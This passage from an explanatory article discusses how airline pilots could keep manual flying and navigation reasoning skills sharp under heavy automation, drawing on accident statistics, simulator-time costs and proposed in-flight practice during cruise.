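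Regulators once paid closer attention to thinking skills. Werfelman reports that the 747 test's researchers said the 1971 findings had guided those who set the limits on time away from flying. But pilots can meet those limits while the computer navigates.

There is good reason for the emphasis on handling. According to figures Leonidov cites, loss of control made up only about 3 percent of accidents between 2012 and 2016 but nearly a third of the fatal ones, and 949 people died. He counted 73 cases of loss of control from 2010 to 2024, and reports on 41 of them mentioned poor manual flying, wrong control movements or late recognition of what the aircraft was doing. But late recognition is a failure of thinking or attention, so the count of 41 doesn't show how many of these accidents better hand flying would have prevented.

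Training for surprise has also become more common. EASA commissioned research on startle and surprise because they can make pilots abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. It observed that airline training already includes unexpected events to some extent. Of the training covered by the rules, this comes closest to practising diagnosis, but a pilot can train for upsets every year without ever having to work out the aircraft's position from two beacons.

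### Time, workload and passengers

Practice in full simulators would take a lot of simulator time. If an airline with 5,000 pilots gave each of them the practice in the 2003 experiment, two 1.8-hour sessions every six months, it would need 36,000 simulator hours a year. That would occupy five simulators for almost 20 hours a day, on top of existing training. Two pilots can share a session, but the one who monitors gets less practice. Most of the programme above would run on desktop trainers instead and take about three hours of each pilot's time a year.

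Ordinary flights provide far more opportunities for practice than simulators, at much lower cost. But working unaided in flight takes the crew's attention away from other tasks, such as the altitude calls that busy pilots often missed in Casner and Schooler's 2015 experiment. If one pilot navigates without the map, the other has to monitor more closely, answer the radio and be ready to step in.

Hand flying also carries some risk for passengers. The 747 pilots had trouble controlling their speed on raw-data missed approaches even in the simulator, so a crew shouldn't practise those for the first time in years near the ground in cloud. It's sensible to practise in clear weather and light traffic, with a rested crew and an automated system ready to take over, but these conditions also leave a pilot the least to work out.

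Thinking skills may be safer to practise in flight than hand-eye skills, because the autopilot can stay on. During the cruise, one pilot could cover their map, work out the aircraft's position from radio beacons and call the next heading. The other pilot would keep the map in view and correct any mistake before the aircraft turned, and the FMC would keep running. The exercise would take some attention, but on a long flight a crew could do it during the hours of cruise when little else needs their attention. Airlines would have to approve the procedure, and no trial of it has been published.

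Crews shouldn't create real faults in flight for practice, so pilots need simulators to practise handling rare failures and confusing instruments. To practise only the reasoning, they can use a desktop trainer that shows conflicting readings. A crew on a real flight can discuss how a blocked airspeed sensor would affect the instruments, but in a simulator the pilots can also see what happens when they trust the false reading.
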